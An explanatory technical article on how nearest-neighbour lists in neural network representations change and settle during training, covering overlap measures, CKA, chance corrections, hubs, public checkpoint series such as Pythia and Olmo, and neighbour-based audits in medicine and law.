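# Nearest neighbours in learned representations: how they form and settle during training

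## Representations, checkpoints and nearest neighbours

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns each input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a heartbeat trace, into a list of numbers. These lists can be treated as points in space, where similar inputs tend to lie close together. The inputs closest to a given one are its nearest neighbours. Researchers look at neighbours to learn which inputs a network treats as alike. People deciding whether to rely on a network also look at them, because a handful of similar cases is far easier to read than a billion weights. Training changes the weights and therefore the neighbours, so any finding about neighbours describes the network at a particular point in training.

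### Layers, training and checkpoints

A neural network is made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of methods for comparing networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the network as a chain of functions, one per layer. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of numbers that layer produces for it, with one entry for each of the layer's units, or neurons. Each input therefore has one representation per layer. Layers are called "lower" if they are near the input and "higher" if they are near the output.

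Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a vector for every token at every layer. Researchers who want a single vector for a whole document can, for instance, take the last token's vector or average the vectors of all the tokens, and the document's neighbours can depend on which method they choose.

At each training step, the program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number measuring how wrong the outputs are) and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known step. A run is one complete training of the network. Each run has its own random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as the starting weights.

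Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for an openly documented family of models. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

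### Measuring closeness

The two most common measures of closeness are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, x·y / (|x||y|). It depends only on direction, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

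Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbours. Of the points (2, 1) and (2, 4), the first is closer to (1, 2) by Euclidean distance, at 1.41 against 2.24. The second is closer by cosine similarity, at 1 against 0.8, because it lies in the same direction as (1, 2) and differs only in being twice as long.

This example uses five short legal cases as the reference set, the fixed set of inputs to compare across checkpoints. The cases and distances are invented.

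- **A.** A tenant withholds rent because the landlord has left the heating broken.
- **B.** A tenant withholds rent over a leaking roof that the landlord will not repair.
- **C.** A tenant withholds rent after losing his job.
- **D.** A shopkeeper refuses to pay for a freezer that arrived broken.
- **E.** A cyclist sues a driver after a collision.

To build the neighbour list of case A, we run all five cases through the network, record their representations at one layer, measure the distance from A to each of the others and keep the k closest. Here k is 2.

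| Case | Distance from A, earlier checkpoint | Distance from A, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| D | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| E | 6.5 | 9.2 |

At the earlier checkpoint, A's nearest neighbours are B and C. At the later one, they are B and D. The list depends only on the ranking of distances, so B stays on it although it has moved further from A, and D joins it mainly because C has moved away. The earlier list fits a grouping by "tenant withholds rent". The later one fits a grouping by "the other side has not kept its part of the bargain", which a lawyer would probably find the more useful analogy. Two neighbours are too few to establish which features determine the grouping.

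### Why raw coordinates do not carry over

Comparing A's vectors at the two checkpoints entry by entry, without looking at its neighbours, can be badly misleading. Suppose A sits at (1, 2), and the whole plane makes a quarter turn between the checkpoints, which moves A to (−2, 1). The cosine similarity between A's old and new vectors is 0, as if they were unrelated. Yet all the other cases have turned too, so A is exactly as far from each of them as before.

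A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity, so (Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y. It therefore preserves lengths, angles and Euclidean distances, which all follow from dot products. Uniform rescaling, which multiplies every vector by the same positive number, preserves angles and multiplies all distances by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Neither change affects neighbour lists, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their catalogue of similarity measures. Adding one constant vector to every representation preserves Euclidean distances but can reorder neighbours under cosine similarity.

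A network's internal vectors can be rotated with almost no effect on what it computes, provided its weights change to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument, which goes back to work by Ashkboos and colleagues in 2024. Suppose part of the network multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W. If a rotation matrix Q is used to replace x with Qx and W with WQᵀ, the product is WQᵀQx = Wx, as before. A matching change to the output weights rotates the result too, and the next layer can do the same. The exception is LayerNorm, a common normalising step that subtracts the average of a vector's entries and so singles out one direction in the space. Otherwise, many sets of weights, each with its own coordinates, compute the same function.

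McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, gives evidence that training does produce these harmless rotations. McCann trained sparse autoencoders, which work as dictionaries of recurring directions in a model's vectors, on independently trained copies of a 70-million-weight language model. A dictionary from one copy reconstructed another copy's vectors worse than a constant guess would have, but after a single fitted rotation it explained 85 to 99% of their variance. McCann reports that the same account holds between checkpoints of one run, which is what matters for following a model through training. The models are tiny by current standards, and the result has not yet been replicated above 10 billion weights.

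Individual neurons are an unreliable guide within a run too. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for programming, through two trillion tokens, and recorded at each checkpoint which 5% of neurons responded most to a given piece of Python grammar. For the constructs with a next token that the grammar dictates, only 14% of the neurons in the set at 84 billion tokens were still in it at the end. The model's loss at those positions stayed mostly flat in the meantime. (These are units inside the layers, so this is a measurement of neurons and says nothing directly about neighbour lists.)

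The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another and tested the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models. This seems to conflict with McCann's finding that the rotation between runs is statistically indistinguishable from a random one. But a gap of 0.02 is small, and whichever result is right, comparing two models coordinate by coordinate misses most of what they share.

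Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against going further and ignoring every invertible linear change, including a stretch along a single axis. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to such stretching, and networks trained from different starting weights arrive at similar Euclidean distances between examples, which suggests that those distances carry information. They propose comparing the similarities between examples instead of the raw features. Their score, CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities, whereas a neighbour list keeps only the closest examples.

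### Neighbour-based audits

In a neighbour-based audit, an auditor takes a new case, finds the past cases the model places closest to it, and judges whether the resemblance is based on features that ought to matter. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traces the idea to a 1999 proposal by Caruana and colleagues and compares it to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a network that sorts single heartbeats into four types. For each new heartbeat, an interface displayed the 50 nearest of some 81,000 training heartbeats, measured by Euclidean distance between 32-number vectors from the last hidden layer. Eleven physicians and three medical students used it. They could check, for instance, whether the neighbours of a beat labelled "ventricular ectopic"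 shared the broad spike that defines the condition. Participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they saw the neighbours, against 73% when they saw which parts of the signal had mattered most. They agreed with its correct predictions slightly more often with the neighbours (70% against 64%). Each participant saw only four wrong predictions per display, so these figures are rough, though both comparisons favour the neighbours.

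Sometimes the auditor can also edit the input. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) revisits a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image classifier had labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images showed basketball players, seven black and three white, many with a ball in the air. When the football was cropped out, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players on green lawns. The ball had evidently contributed to the first label, perhaps alongside skin colour. But the search covered only images of the predicted class, so the neighbours had to change when the label did. The change of label is therefore stronger evidence than the change of neighbours.

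Law is a natural setting, because lawyers reason from precedent and retrieval systems already represent cases as vectors, as Tang et al. (2025) do with a language model in *ReaKase-8B*. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial work, addresses the main danger by requiring a model to tell leading authorities from "superficially similar but distinct cases". In *LegalPincite* (2026), a collection of legal search queries, about 67% of the queries analysed had some irrelevant paragraph that matched their wording more closely than the relevant one did. That figure measures overlap of words, not distance between vectors, but it gives an auditor who found case C beside case A a reason to look further.

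Nearest neighbours also don't fully describe a model's behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with similar representations can give different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations. An auditor who finds a model's neighbours reasonable therefore still has to check its outputs.

The auditor examines one checkpoint, but the developer may then train the model on another trillion tokens, or post-train it, before releasing it. An auditor who saw the toy model at the earlier checkpoint would have objected to C, but the objection would no longer have applied at the later one. A list that is sound at the time of the audit can also come to include a poor analogy afterwards. The findings of an audit may therefore not apply to the model that people end up using.

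### Public checkpoint series

Answering it requires the intermediate weights, and many developers who publish a model release only the final ones. The main exception for several years has been *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of 16 language models. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with each size trained separately on two versions of the data. All models trained on the same version received the data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens and the whole run about 300 billion. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) uses these checkpoints to track neighbour lists directly.

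Pythia has one run per size and data version, so it cannot show how much of a result is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. In these runs the seed changes both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, so a difference between two runs does not by itself show whether the weights or the batches caused it.

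The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and extend into post-training. Ettinger and colleagues released all intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion weights. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints that runs to step 1,413,814 in pretraining, with 47,600 more steps in the second stage and 11,921 in the third. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses public checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model to follow it from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the final assistant.

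The public material lacks many runs of a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because they lacked computing power. They mention one set of larger models, ten with 7 billion weights each, trained from different seeds and with 21 checkpoints analysed, but its owners have not released the checkpoints.

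## Measuring how much neighbours change between checkpoints

The simplest way to measure change between two checkpoints is to count how many of an input's k nearest neighbours are the same at both. Dividing this count by k gives the neighbourhood overlap. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure to compare the layers of image classifiers, and it works equally well for comparing one layer at two points in training.

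### Neighbourhood overlap

Write Lₛ(i) for the neighbour list of input i at checkpoint s, and Lₜ(i) for its list at checkpoint t. The overlap across a reference set of N inputs is

O(s, t) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Lₛ(i) ∩ Lₜ(i)| / k

To compute the neighbour overlap between two checkpoints, a researcher lists each input's k nearest neighbours at both checkpoints, using the same layer and reference set. The overlap for each input is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by k, and the final score is the average over all inputs.

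In the toy example, case A kept one of its two neighbours, so its overlap is 1/2. With only four candidates, two drawn at random would also match one of the original two on average, so this overlap is not evidence of partial stability.

The general chance level follows from the same reasoning. If the second list is a random draw of k from N−1 candidates, each name on the first list has a probability of k/(N−1) of being on the second. The expected overlap is therefore k/(N−1). Suppose an input keeps 7 of its 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.70. With 1,001 inputs the chance level is 10/1,000, or 0.01. With 51 inputs it is 10/50, or 0.20. The usual correction rescales the overlap so that chance becomes 0 and identity stays at 1:

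corrected overlap = (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives (0.70 − 0.01)/0.99, about 0.70, for the larger set and (0.70 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.625, for the smaller. The overlap for any single input is also noisy when the set is small. With N = 51, about one list in ten would share four or more of its ten neighbours by chance.

Subtracting chance agreement is better than dividing by it, because with a large reference set chance is so close to zero that almost any agreement is a large multiple of it. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal vectors of different language models on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs with k = 10, where chance is about 0.002. The raw vectors overlapped by 0.03 to 0.11, which is 15 to 55 times chance but at most about one shared neighbour in ten.

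### When a list has to survive

Distances always shift a little between checkpoints, and it is possible to work out how much shifting a list can take. Sort the distances from an input as d₁, d₂ and so on, and suppose no distance changes by more than ε. The k-th neighbour ends up no further away than dₖ + ε, and the nearest outsider no closer than dₖ₊₁ − ε. The outsider cannot overtake as long as dₖ + ε < dₖ₊₁ − ε, which is to say

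dₖ₊₁ − dₖ > 2ε

If an input's tenth-nearest neighbour is at distance 1.00 and its eleventh is at 1.30, the gap is 0.30, so its ten nearest neighbours stay the same as long as every distance changes by less than 0.15. If the eleventh is at 1.02 instead, they are guaranteed to stay the same only if every distance changes by less than 0.01. A round of training that changes distances by up to 0.05 therefore keeps the same ten neighbours in the first case but may well change them in the second.

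This is why inputs in crowded regions tend to change first, because many candidates lie at nearly the same distance. The crowding that matters is at the edge of the list. For example, eleven near-identical rent disputes, far from every other case, have very stable lists of ten, because each dispute's list is the other ten. If there were a twelfth, every list would have to leave out one dispute that is barely farther away than the rest. Even then, any neighbour closer than dₖ₊₁ − 2ε stays on the list.

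The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a neighbour list to survive. In the toy example, C and D were at distances 2.4 and 3.9 from A, a gap of 1.5, so A's list was sure to survive if every distance changed by less than 0.75. C moved by 2.2, which is well over that limit. Doubling every distance would also break the condition but leave the list unchanged, so it makes sense to divide out the overall scale before estimating ε.

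Neighbour lists can change even without further training. The same checkpoint can give slightly different vectors on different hardware, at a different numerical precision or in differently composed batches, and fast search programs sometimes return only approximate neighbours. The resulting change in the lists is the noise floor. Measuring it only requires processing the reference set twice with the same checkpoint, under the range of conditions that will apply across checkpoints, and computing the overlap between the two sets of lists. If that overlap is 0.98, an overlap of 0.97 between successive checkpoints is barely evidence of learning. The gap condition implies that the noise will be concentrated in crowded regions, where real change also shows up first.

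Published work seldom includes this check for neighbour lists. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* includes a related check, repeating its measures of overall shape on five different samples of text. The results varied by about 1% or less. But those measures summarise half a million vectors at once, so their stability does not imply that lists of ten neighbours are stable.

### Which checkpoint to compare with

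Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one gives a rate of change, but small changes can add up even when every overlap is high. For example, if successive checkpoints always overlap by 0.95, very different amounts of the original list could remain after 14 steps. If each step replaced a random 5% of the list and no original neighbours came back, the share left would be 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. In the worst case, every neighbour lost would come from the original list, and 14 losses of 5 percentage points would leave 0.30. In the best case, the same few marginal neighbours would keep dropping out and returning, and the list would stay nearly the same.

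Doimo and colleagues' data allow a comparison with a real network, though across layers and not across training. In the middle of ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, adjacent layers had an overlap of about 0.95, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of each image's neighbours. If neighbours were lost independently at that rate, half would be gone after about 14 layers. Some neighbours may have returned, but 0.95 is a rounded figure, and a true value of 0.97 would be enough to explain the difference.

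The overlap between adjacent checkpoints also depends on how far apart they are. Pythia's early checkpoints are much closer together than its later ones, so points on a single curve of adjacent overlaps compare checkpoints separated by different amounts of training.

The final checkpoint is the other common baseline. It is useful for measuring how early the network resembles the one that its developer released. But the curve has to reach 1 at the end, because the last comparison is between the final checkpoint and itself. If lists drift forever at the independent rate of 0.95 per checkpoint, and count as settled once they overlap with the final ones by at least 0.80, they appear to settle four checkpoints before the end, since 0.95⁴ is 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. That is checkpoint 16 in a run of 20 and checkpoint 96 in a run of 100, even though the lists never settle in either run. A stricter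 definition, which requires high overlap with *every* later checkpoint, detects lists that move away and later return, but it still can't show whether the lists would have changed with further training.

Overlap with a separately trained model is not forced to rise to 1. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* uses both kinds of baseline, comparing Pythia checkpoints with Pythia's own final state and with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. If overlap with an outside model stops rising, the lists probably already contain the neighbours that the two models share. The rest of each list may still be changing, which this overlap cannot detect. Dating when neighbours settle therefore requires at least two of these baselines.

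### Choosing k, the reference set and the vectors

An overlap of 0.70 means little without k, the number of neighbours compared, and N, the number of candidates, and the ratio between them matters more than either number alone. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared an image model's neighbours for pictures with a language model's neighbours for the matching captions. With k = 10, the overlap was 0.135 for 1,024 pairs and 0.008 for 15 million candidates. When k was kept at 1% of the set's size, the overlap stayed roughly constant as the set grew.

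Their explanation is that in a sparse set two models can agree merely because nothing closer is available. For a photograph of a car, both will retrieve whatever other car the set contains. In a dense set, the image model finds a car in the same pose, the language model finds a caption about the same make, and the agreement disappears. Two language models of 3 and 13 billion weights, given the same captions, still agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time at every set size up to a million. So the fall reflects a real difference between language and image models, which the small set had hidden. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) follows the same logic in setting k at 1% of the reference set.

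The heartbeat interface described earlier displayed the 50 nearest of some 81,000 examples, or 0.06% of them. A study that tracks 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs looks at the nearest 1%, a share about 16 times as large. Stability at 1% does not establish that the cases an auditor sees will stay the same between checkpoints.

The choice of k affects the height of a neighbour-overlap curve more than its shape. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, used k = 10 to compare a layer's neighbours with known protein families and k = 30 to compare them with image classes. They found the same qualitative trend across layers for other values of k.

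The make-up of the reference set can change the overlap as much as k does. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of image models on photographs sorted into classes. The overlaps ran from 0.48 to 0.68 with one photograph per class, and from 0.73 to 0.82 for the same models with twenty per class. In the second set, every photograph had 19 others of its class, and the models filled their lists of ten neighbours with these. Two random draws of ten from 19 overlap by 10/19, or 0.53, on average, so much of the apparent agreement is only agreement about the class. The formula k/(N−1) does not correct for this, because it gives the overlap expected when neighbours are drawn at random from all N−1 candidates.

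Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Koepke and colleagues removed them before measuring, but most of the matches that remained in the largest sets were duplicates the filter had missed. Legal filings written from templates would be prone to the same inflation.

Studies also differ in which vectors they compare and how. Doimo and colleagues and Valeriani and colleagues used Euclidean distance, while *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* uses cosine similarity. Both measures give the same ranking if all vectors are first scaled to length 1, because then |x − y|² = 2 − 2(x·y). Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence, whereas *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* treats 10,000 single tokens as the inputs, with k = 10. Findings about tokens are weak evidence about documents, because the nearest neighbours of the word "rent" in one sentence may simply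 be "rent" in other sentences, and a list like that could be stable long before the model handles whole disputes sensibly.

### Hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, can appear in the neighbour lists of very many others. Doimo and colleagues found an extreme case in layer 34 of ResNet152, using 90,000 photographs. The ten most frequent photographs appeared in almost half of all neighbour lists (presumably on average, since the most frequent one appeared in 75,663, or 84%). Most of these hubs were very plain pictures, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

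Hubs raise the overlap even when the two checkpoints don't agree about the neighbours of individual inputs. If input j appears in a share pⱼ of the lists at one checkpoint and a share qⱼ at the other, two otherwise unrelated lists will have Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ neighbours in common on average. For example, with k = 30, ten hubs that each appear in half of the lists at both checkpoints contribute 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 shared neighbours. That alone gives an overlap of 0.083, compared with a nominal chance level of 0.0003 for 90,000 inputs.

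A better baseline compares each input's neighbour list at the first checkpoint with a different input's list at the second. The lists themselves are unchanged, so hubs stay hubs, and any remaining overlap is due to them. It also helps to report how often the most frequent inputs appear in the lists. A hub is close to nearly everything, so an auditor who sees one beside a new case learns very little about that case.

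### CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Most studies of how representations change do not use neighbour lists at all. The commonest measure is CKA. It starts from a table of dot products between every pair of inputs at each checkpoint, after subtracting the average vector. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives a helpful way to picture the next step: treat each table as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two. If X and Y hold the centred representations, with one row per input, the linear version is

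CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Like neighbour lists, CKA ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. Unlike them, it gives most weight to the large-scale layout.

The two can diverge completely. The table below gives invented positions for eight cases. In the first arrangement, four cases lie far to the right and four far to the left, and b and c swap places, as do f and g. In the second, the cases form four tight pairs along a line, and the pairs move.

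| Case | Swap within groups: earlier | Swap within groups: later | Pairs move: earlier | Pairs move: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 1.1) | (10, 1.1) | −3.1 | 0.9 |
| b | (10, 0.9) | (10, −0.9) | −2.9 | 1.1 |
| c | (10, −0.9) | (10, 0.9) | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| d | (10, −1.1) | (10, −1.1) | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| e | (−10, 1.1) | (−10, 1.1) | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| f | (−10, 0.9) | (−10, −0.9) | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| g | (−10, −0.9) | (−10, 0.9) | 2.9 | −1.1 |
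| h | (−10, −1.1) | (−10, −1.1) | 3.1 | −0.9 |

After the swap, every case has a new nearest neighbour (a's was b and is now c), so the overlap at k = 1 is 0. CKA is still 0.9999, because the distance between the two groups is far larger than the changes within them. When the pairs move, every case keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1, but CKA is below 0.00001. At k = 3, the overlap is 1 for the swap, since each case's list is just the rest of its group, and 1/3 for the moving pairs. A claim based on CKA that "representations barely changed" is therefore compatible with almost any amount of change in the nearest neighbours.

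SVCCA and PWCCA build on canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of one checkpoint's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. SVCCA first discards the directions along which the activations vary little, and averages the resulting correlations. PWCCA uses a weighted average, with more weight on the sums that account for more of the representation.

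Stretching one axis of a representation can change which points are nearest neighbours, but it doesn't change canonical correlations. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2), but stretching the first axis threefold moves it to (3, 0), which is further away than (0, 2). *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* therefore goes too far in calling neighbour overlap "invariant to the global linear transformations", since it is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling.

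The trouble with CKA gets worse when a few directions dominate the variance, as they often do in language models, because CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. In the swap example, the horizontal variance is 99 times the vertical, so the horizontal direction counts nearly 10,000 times as much. Koepke and colleagues compared an image model with a language model and found that the top three directions held about 30% of each model's variance but 80% of CKA's weight. They also computed a rank correlation between the two models' pairwise distances, which gives small differences full weight. It fell from 0.75 with three directions to 0.55 with all of them, while CKA fell by 0.01.

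One remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that the inputs vary equally in every direction. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* whitens the representations before computing CKA, because the transformers it covers have one dominant direction and the Mamba models do not. Whitening would also reorder neighbours, so the paper's whitened CKA scores and unwhitened neighbour lists describe different geometries.

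### What survives a correction for chance

CKA also has a chance level, but a much less convenient one than k/(N−1). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that for unrelated representations it grows roughly as the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wide networks can look alike on a small reference set for this reason alone. The score is also inflated when there is some real similarity. With a fixed number of inputs, it rises towards 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

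Their correction works for any measure. They keep one set of representations fixed, shuffle which row of the other belongs to which input, and recompute the score. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of scores expected when the pairing is meaningless. If τ is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed, the corrected score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the original score is below τ. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs to search. In that case, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once, and τ is calculated from the best match in each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure for all of its measures.

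The shuffle does not correct neighbour-list overlap for shared hubs, because it relabels the neighbours along with the inputs. A hub at one checkpoint no longer lines up with the same hub at the other, so the expected overlap is exactly k/(N−1), however many hubs there are. Removing the contribution of shared hubs requires the list-swapping baseline described above.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the well-known claim that image and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. They used 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models was 0.86 by linear CKA and 0.85 by neighbour overlap at k = 10. After the correction, it was 0.45 by CKA and 0.84 by neighbour overlap. All 204 pairs stayed more similar than chance by both measures, but the upward trend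 in CKA mostly disappeared.

One version of CKA responds only to very close points and to exactly how close they are. After correction, it showed almost no similarity between the models. The models partly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues dispute how local this agreement is. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. Their own image and caption models also agreed at that coarse setting, but the agreement collapsed at finer ones. They seem to be right. Models share rough neighbourhoods, but the agreement doesn't extend to the few closest items in a large collection.

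All of these comparisons are between different models. Within one training run, the width and number of layers stay the same, so the worst distortions that Gröger and colleagues identified should affect every checkpoint about equally. The effect may still vary, because CKA's chance level depends on how many directions the vectors effectively spread over, which can change during training even though the width does not. Recomputing the shuffled baseline at each checkpoint corrects for this. Comparisons between layers also need a correction for the overlap between each layer's untrained state and its final state.

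### Scores for single inputs

An average overlap of 0.70 could mean that every input kept seven of its ten neighbours, or that 70% of inputs kept all ten and the rest kept none. The difference matters to someone who relies on the neighbours of one particular case. Doimo and colleagues found something close to the second pattern in layer 151 of ResNet152, where they measured the share of each photograph's neighbours that belonged to its own class. The share was near 0 for some photographs and near 1 for others.

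The overlap formula gives each input a score before averaging, so reporting the spread of scores takes no extra work. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a smoother alternative, PNKA (pointwise normalised kernel alignment). PNKA computes an input's dot products with all the inputs at each checkpoint, then takes the cosine between the two resulting vectors. Because it uses every input, not only the nearest k, the score doesn't jump when one input narrowly replaces another among the nearest k. It measures neighbours less directly, although Kolling and colleagues found that images with higher scores did share more neighbours.

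Kolling and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Earlier studies had reported a CKA above 0.9 for such pairs, which suggests nearly identical representations. Most of the 10,000 test images scored highly, but about 710 on average scored below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed disproportionately often on these low-scoring images, and whenever they disagreed, at least one was wrong. If the same holds between checkpoints, which they did not test, the inputs with the least stable neighbours will often be the ones an auditor most needs to examine.

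## When neighbourhoods settle during pretraining

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, by Amit Ben-Artzy and Roy Schwartz, provides the most direct evidence on when neighbour lists settle. In Pythia, the neighbours of single tokens seem to take much of their final form in the first 4% of pretraining. Studies that use other measures mostly report later settling, but they compare different things, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

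### Neighbour lists in Pythia

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared two architectures, the transformer Pythia and the state-space model Mamba. Pythia's computation for each token draws directly on all the earlier tokens, while Mamba compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Both split text into tokens the same way, so the same 10,000 tokens can serve as the reference set for each. The vectors come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used cosine similarity and k = 10, which makes the chance level 0.001.

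The fully trained Pythia and Mamba models had a "remarkably high" overlap at corresponding depths. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz repeated the comparison with Pythia's earlier checkpoints. By step 5,000 of 143,000 (about 10 billion tokens), Pythia's overlap with Mamba had reached its later level. The choice of tokens has little effect on these scores. Across five separate batches of 2,000 tokens, the standard error averaged 0.005 and reached at most about 0.011.

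The overlap is plotted, but its value is not given in the text. It is almost certainly below 1, because separately trained language models rarely agree completely.

At step 5,000, Pythia was about as similar to Mamba as to its own final state. If its overlap with the final state was 0.7, for example, then on average three of each token's ten final neighbours were still missing and appeared at some point in the remaining 96% of training. The early date therefore applies only to the neighbours the two architectures share.

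The overall shape of Pythia's representations took longer to settle. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions, and how much of their variance lies along the direction in which they vary most. Both measures stabilised only after about 25% of training, or roughly 36,000 steps. The effective number of dimensions rose and then fell. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* describes a similar sequence in OLMo and in Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, with a rapid collapse at the start, then a long expansion, then compression.

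Neighbour lists can stay the same through such changes. If two distant groups of tokens move further apart, more of the variance lies along the line between them, but each token keeps the same nearest neighbours within its own group.

The step-5,000 result has three main limits. It concerns single tokens, not whole documents. It also rests on checkpoints from one model family. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the same high overlap between the finished versions of another pair, Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B, but had no intermediate checkpoints to show when it formed. Finally, they could only compare one checkpoint with the next. The agreement may have formed well before step 5,000, and they would have missed any list that changed and then changed back between two checkpoints.

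### Later dates from CKA

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) had earlier used CKA to study the same models in *Tending Towards Stability*. They compared each layer of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with the same layer at the final checkpoint. They concluded that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training, while those of the smaller ones converge later and less steadily. At the 20% mark, the 2.8-billion-weight model had an average CKA of 0.8 for its MLP layers, which process each token separately, and 0.7 for its attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens. The 70- and 160-million-weight models were at about 0.5.

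A score of 0.7 or 0.8 leaves room for a lot of further change, so "stabilise" is too strong a word. The scores are also a poor guide to nearest neighbours, as the swap example showed. They measure what each layer adds to the residual stream, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the stream itself. A layer's contribution can keep changing while the stream, which also includes the contributions of all the layers below, changes much less.

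The difference between large and small models is still informative, because the measure, the data and the number of steps were the same for all five. Diehl Martinez and colleagues tried to explain it by the effective rank of each layer's weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the layer can write. Attention layers that kept a high effective rank throughout training also tended to converge early, with a correlation between 0.73 and 1.00 depending on the model. For MLP layers, the correlation ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. They describe this only as a correlation, and did not test whether raising the rank would speed up convergence.

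If neighbour lists follow the same pattern, the settling time measured in a small model will overestimate the settling time in a large one. But the largest model here has only 2.8 billion weights, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

### Common words before rare ones

An average over inputs can level off while some inputs' neighbours are still changing. The clearest case is a language model's vocabulary embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Each token has one such vector, whatever sentence it appears in.

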